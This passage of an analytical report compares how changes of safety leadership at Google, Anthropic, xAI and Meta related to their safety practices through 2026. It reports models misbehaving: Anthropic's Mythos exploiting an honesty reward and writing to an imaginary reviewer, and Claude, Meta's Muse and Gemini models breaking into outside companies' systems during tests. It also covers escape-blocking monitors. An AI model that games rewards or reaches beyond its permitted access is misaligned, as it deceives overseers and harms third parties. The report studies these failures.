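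Astra's capabilities explain much of the remaining change. The 2025 framework already required stronger controls for a model at the Critical level, so OpenAI should have restricted Astra in August even if Heidecke had stayed. His teams had helped apply the same framework to less capable models.

Outside pressure probably affected what OpenAI disclosed more than how it trained models. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating the company, but their subpoena covered advertising, user data and internal policies, according to The Next Web. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and would want credible outsiders to vouch for it, which makes the embedded assessors attractive. But the listing also created pressure against such scrutiny, since investors want revenue.

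Outsiders cannot identify a single cause for several of the changes. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and Astra as reasons for the August pause, and either alone might have been enough. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team came weeks after the attack, but it also followed the July reorganisation, and Constantin's article linked it to the planned listing. Christiano's appointment could reflect the incidents, the listing or the board's own wishes.

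The shorter release cycles, GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviour and the Australian intrusion all came before Heidecke left. Zeff and aidatumpoint both place the reorganisation before his departure too, and Chen explained it as a response to the pace of training. If that order is right, OpenAI changed who its safety teams answered to before its safety leader changed.

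## What happened when safety leaders changed, or stayed, at other AI developers?

At Google, an AI ethics team kept working after losing both of its leaders. At Anthropic, one executive has apparently held the main safety post since October 2024, while the company rewrote the policy he is responsible for. The Anthropic case is especially useful because the changes can't be attributed to the arrival of a new safety officer.

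### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a small Google research group that studied how AI can harm people. In December 2020, executives demanded that Gebru retract a paper criticising the kind of language model Google was building, or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru said Google then fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation, according to Fortune (2021). In January Google locked Mitchell out of its network, and on 19 February it dismissed her, saying she had removed confidential documents and colleagues' private data from its systems.

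The day before, Google had put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of responsible AI. She had helped keep YouTube and Google's advertising systems running, and had moderated a meeting between research executives and angry staff a few days after Gebru's exit. The Business Standard's *Google names exec to oversee responsible AI research after staff unrest* reports that she would manage ten teams, including a dozen scientists working on AI ethics. Those scientists had worked under Samy Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell considered an ally. Bengio lost them in the reorganisation and resigned in April, according to Fortune.

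Within three months, the ethics researchers got a new boss and a new reporting line, and became part of a larger organisation. Google also made promises that outsiders could check later. In May 2021, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 people and increase their funding. Google also reportedly told staff that it would set clear rules for reviewing research on sensitive topics.

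A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that the company would not say how many people it had added or whether it had changed the review process. Alex Hanna, a researcher who had left that February to join Gebru's new institute, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna said Croak had encouraged the team to continue its research, but getting approval to publish was still difficult and depended heavily on who reviewed the paper. A supportive leader had apparently not fixed the review process that started the dispute.

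The team's power over products didn't grow either. Google's product divisions could ignore it, because no rule required them to ask for an ethics review. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, said researchers had to convince product teams that ethics would make a product better, and that teams who weren't convinced would carry on. YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews, and Lemoine thought this was because they hear from customers when something goes wrong. Dylan Baker, who left with Hanna, saw little incentive for other teams to make changes for ethical reasons.

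Hanna and Baker had left unhappy, and Google had just placed Lemoine on leave, though Lemoine still thought the company was heading in the right direction. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said the merger gave the teams one set of leaders, which let them agree on goals and build tools to produce model cards more automatically. A model card is a short document describing what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues had proposed model cards in 2018, so one of the practices that spread under Croak came from the leaders Google had pushed out.

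Google has reorganised this work several times since. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up a different team, Responsible Innovation, which checked new products against the company's AI principles. The team's founder had recently stepped down. That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai moved the responsible AI research teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models. Mark Chen gave a similar reason at OpenAI two years later. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

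Publishing also became harder, for reasons that had more to do with competition than with ethics or anything Croak did. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that after ChatGPT appeared, Google told its AI researchers to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting again and could delay strategically important papers by six months. Google's biography *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology* still gives her 2021 title, but the latest date in it is 2022, so it may be out of date.

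### A new officer at Anthropic, then a new policy

Anthropic's only known change of Responsible Scaling Officer was quiet by comparison. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, who had held the post for about a year. Both were co-founders and kept their senior technical jobs. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported the handover together with version 2.0 of the policy, so Kaplan inherited new rules that the company must have written largely under McCandlish. It also repeated Anthropic's core commitment not to train or deploy a model without safeguards that kept its risks below acceptable levels.

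The larger changes came later, apparently all with Kaplan in the post. The table lists the main ones, taken from Anthropic's own change log.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows up to six months of improvements to a model between full rounds of testing, instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds danger thresholds, but drops a promise to design tests for the next safety level in advance |
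| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires security that can stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model at the third safety level |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Makes the strictest safety measures a recommendation for the whole industry |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Guarantees the complete Risk Report to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance |

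Not all of these changes loosened the rules, and Anthropic gave reasons for those that did. It said, for example, that testing every three months had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Version 2.2 is harder to judge because it took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which the company activated the third safety level. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but relaxing a standard in the same month the company first had to meet it naturally attracts suspicion.

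Version 3.0 raised the same problem on a larger scale. GovAI notes that the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

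The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competitors doesn't rebut this, because the company also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause was meant to hold even when pausing would hurt the company.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered further duties under the old policy. Anthropic was already publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. Its safety leader hadn't changed, so more capable models and stronger competitors are a much better explanation for the rewrite.

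Kaplan may still have mattered a great deal. The officer helps propose changes to the policy, so he probably supported this one, and a different officer might have refused.

Anthropic has replaced some firm commitments with public goals that have target dates, and it reports its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A company can evidently get work done by setting public goals, but Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself, and nothing obliges it to delay a model if it misses a goal.

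### Stricter practice under looser rules

Anthropic's practices became stricter in the same months that its policy became more flexible. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several costly decisions from that spring. In February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty.

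By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments they were using and removed these until they were fixed. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their normal jobs.

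This changed incentives by shifting resources, on a larger scale than most safety leaders could order. It also changed product staff's daily work. It began before the July incidents that embarrassed the company, so it can't have been a reaction to them. Anthropic says it acted because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers and because the company's own use of AI agents had outgrown its defences.

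Anthropic published this account on 31 August, a month after admitting that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so it had strong reason to emphasise earlier precautions. But it also disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. The spring effort had also neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors, which is where the July incidents happened.

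### Leike, Sharma and Coxon

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI. According to TechCrunch, he led a new alignment team and reported to Kaplan. His move isn't a good test of what one leader can do under different management, because Anthropic already had a strong alignment group. That January, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had published a well-known experiment in which models kept hidden bad behaviour through safety training. Leike had fought over computing power at OpenAI, and Anthropic hasn't published how much his new team received. His arrival didn't prevent the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy.

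Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, left Anthropic in February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy. He ran only that team and had no known power over releases, although Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* calls him a safety chief. He wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most", but also about bioweapons and other global crises. No public evidence shows that he left because of the policy rewrite.

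Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. He didn't lead safety work either. He was a researcher who helped train new models, and he had moved from OpenAI earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave it up shortly before Anthropic listed its shares.

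His complaint was mainly about the race between companies. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had come to believe that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. If he is right, better safety leaders at Anthropic would not solve the problem.

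Anthropic did not immediately comment on Coxon's departure, but Hubinger, its alignment science lead, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Managers rarely agree with someone who has just resigned in protest, and Hubinger's reply suggests that senior staff at Anthropic can talk openly about the danger. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving similar warnings for years, so public criticism of a particular launch would be a harder test of whether staff can speak freely.

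Anthropic publicly supported slowing down before Coxon resigned. A week earlier, the company had written that the world would benefit from a coordinated slowdown as soon as possible, and that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for one.

### The same summer under different leaders

In summer 2026 Anthropic faced a problem very similar to OpenAI's, but kept its safety officer. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,000 evaluation runs, where it found the cases.

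The two companies then did many of the same things.

| Response | OpenAI, with new safety leaders | Anthropic, with the same safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| Monitoring | Required staff to clear critical alerts within 30 minutes or pause | Built software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
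| Outside scrutiny | Agreements with four embedded assessors | Employee-like access for six METR staff |
| Releases | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Paused general release of new advanced models |

This comparison makes it harder to credit Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain with the changes at OpenAI, since Anthropic made similar ones without anyone new in charge. The comparison is imperfect because the companies watch each other closely, and either may have copied some of the other's measures. New leaders could also have affected how well OpenAI carried out its changes, which a list of announcements wouldn't show.

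Anthropic announced the METR arrangement on 15 October and compared the six evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Like OpenAI's assessors, the evaluators have no say over training or release, so the arrangement doesn't change who makes those decisions. But they may be able to determine things that outsiders currently have to take on trust, such as whether reviewers still dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic had planned an independent METR review of the July incidents since August, which suggests those incidents were the main reason for the arrangement. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to want to look trustworthy.

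On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed its next training run from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the training delay proactive and not a response to a specific danger. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic will move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related projects. The company also plans to test a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one.

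The revised scaling policy doesn't appear to have required any of this, though Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause. Someone who had read only the policy would have expected Anthropic to be less cautious in 2026 than in 2024. Amodei announced the decision, and Kaplan's part in it isn't public.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This is weak evidence against the fear that shareholders will always punish delay. However, the company's market value had already fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion in less than two weeks, and one day's trading could reflect many things. Investors might react differently if a rival used those six weeks to take Anthropic's customers.

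### xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Its best-known safety figure in 2025 was an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Within the company, safety work was divided. CNN reported in January 2026 that Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, had recently left, as had Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. They gave no public reasons.

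xAI's practices had already been erratic while they were there. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a final version, and finished it in August. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised, and it published one about six weeks later.

Around the time the three left, Grok users were making sexualised images of real people without their consent, including some of children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. In mid-January, after regulators in several countries opened investigations or blocked Grok, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Losing three safety leaders may have slowed that response, but a source told CNN that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool before the scandal. His preferences could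 explain both the weak safeguards and the departures.

xAI changed its practice under pressure from governments. A former employee told The Verge in February that safety was "a dead org" at the company. That is one anonymous opinion, and turnover went far beyond safety. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by then, according to Eastern Eye.

### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to generative AI products. In the summer of 2025 it gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Summer Yue, who had worked with Wang at Scale, became director of alignment there, so the safety leader, her boss and the division were all new at the same time.

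Before that reorganisation, and before Yue arrived, Meta had begun making large changes to who approved its products and how. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Instead of waiting for human reviewers to approve changes to Facebook or Instagram before launch, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that people would still assess new and complicated problems. In October it laid off staff in its risk organisation as automation took over more of the work.

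The clearest tightening of safety rules came at Meta, after press coverage. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist had approved the rules, along with its legal, policy and engineering staff. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and soon began training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers.

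In the summer of 2026, Meta's Muse model also broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test by the start-up Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet. Anthropic's July incidents had much the same cause, although Anthropic had different safety leaders and a much older safety policy. Both companies had relied on a contractor's test environment being cut off from the internet. Google disclosed a third case only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. It said in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Companies across the industry had this failure, but they differed in how willing they were to look for it and report it.

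### Comparing the developers

The table treats Anthropic's succession in 2024 and its changes in 2026 as separate cases, because only the first involved a new safety officer.

| Company | Change of leader | Change of structure | Observed change | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020–22 | Gebru and Mitchell out; Croak in | Ethics teams merged under Croak | More coordination and automated model cards; no clear change in research review or power over products | The merger, and public anger over the dismissals |
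| Anthropic, 2024 | Kaplan succeeded McCandlish | None known in the officer's position | Less frequent testing and wider duties for the officer; core commitment kept | The policy revision was already under way |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None known in the officer's post | METR staff given access | Looser commitments; training freeze, staff moved to security, releases paused | Stronger models, competitors and the July incidents |
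| xAI, 2025–26 | Stark, Mu and Chen left | SpaceX bought the company | Late safety documents; limits on image editing | Regulators' pressure and Musk's preferences |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Yue became director of alignment | New superintelligence division; risk reviews automated | Fewer human reviews; stricter rules for teenagers' chatbots | Cost-cutting and press coverage |
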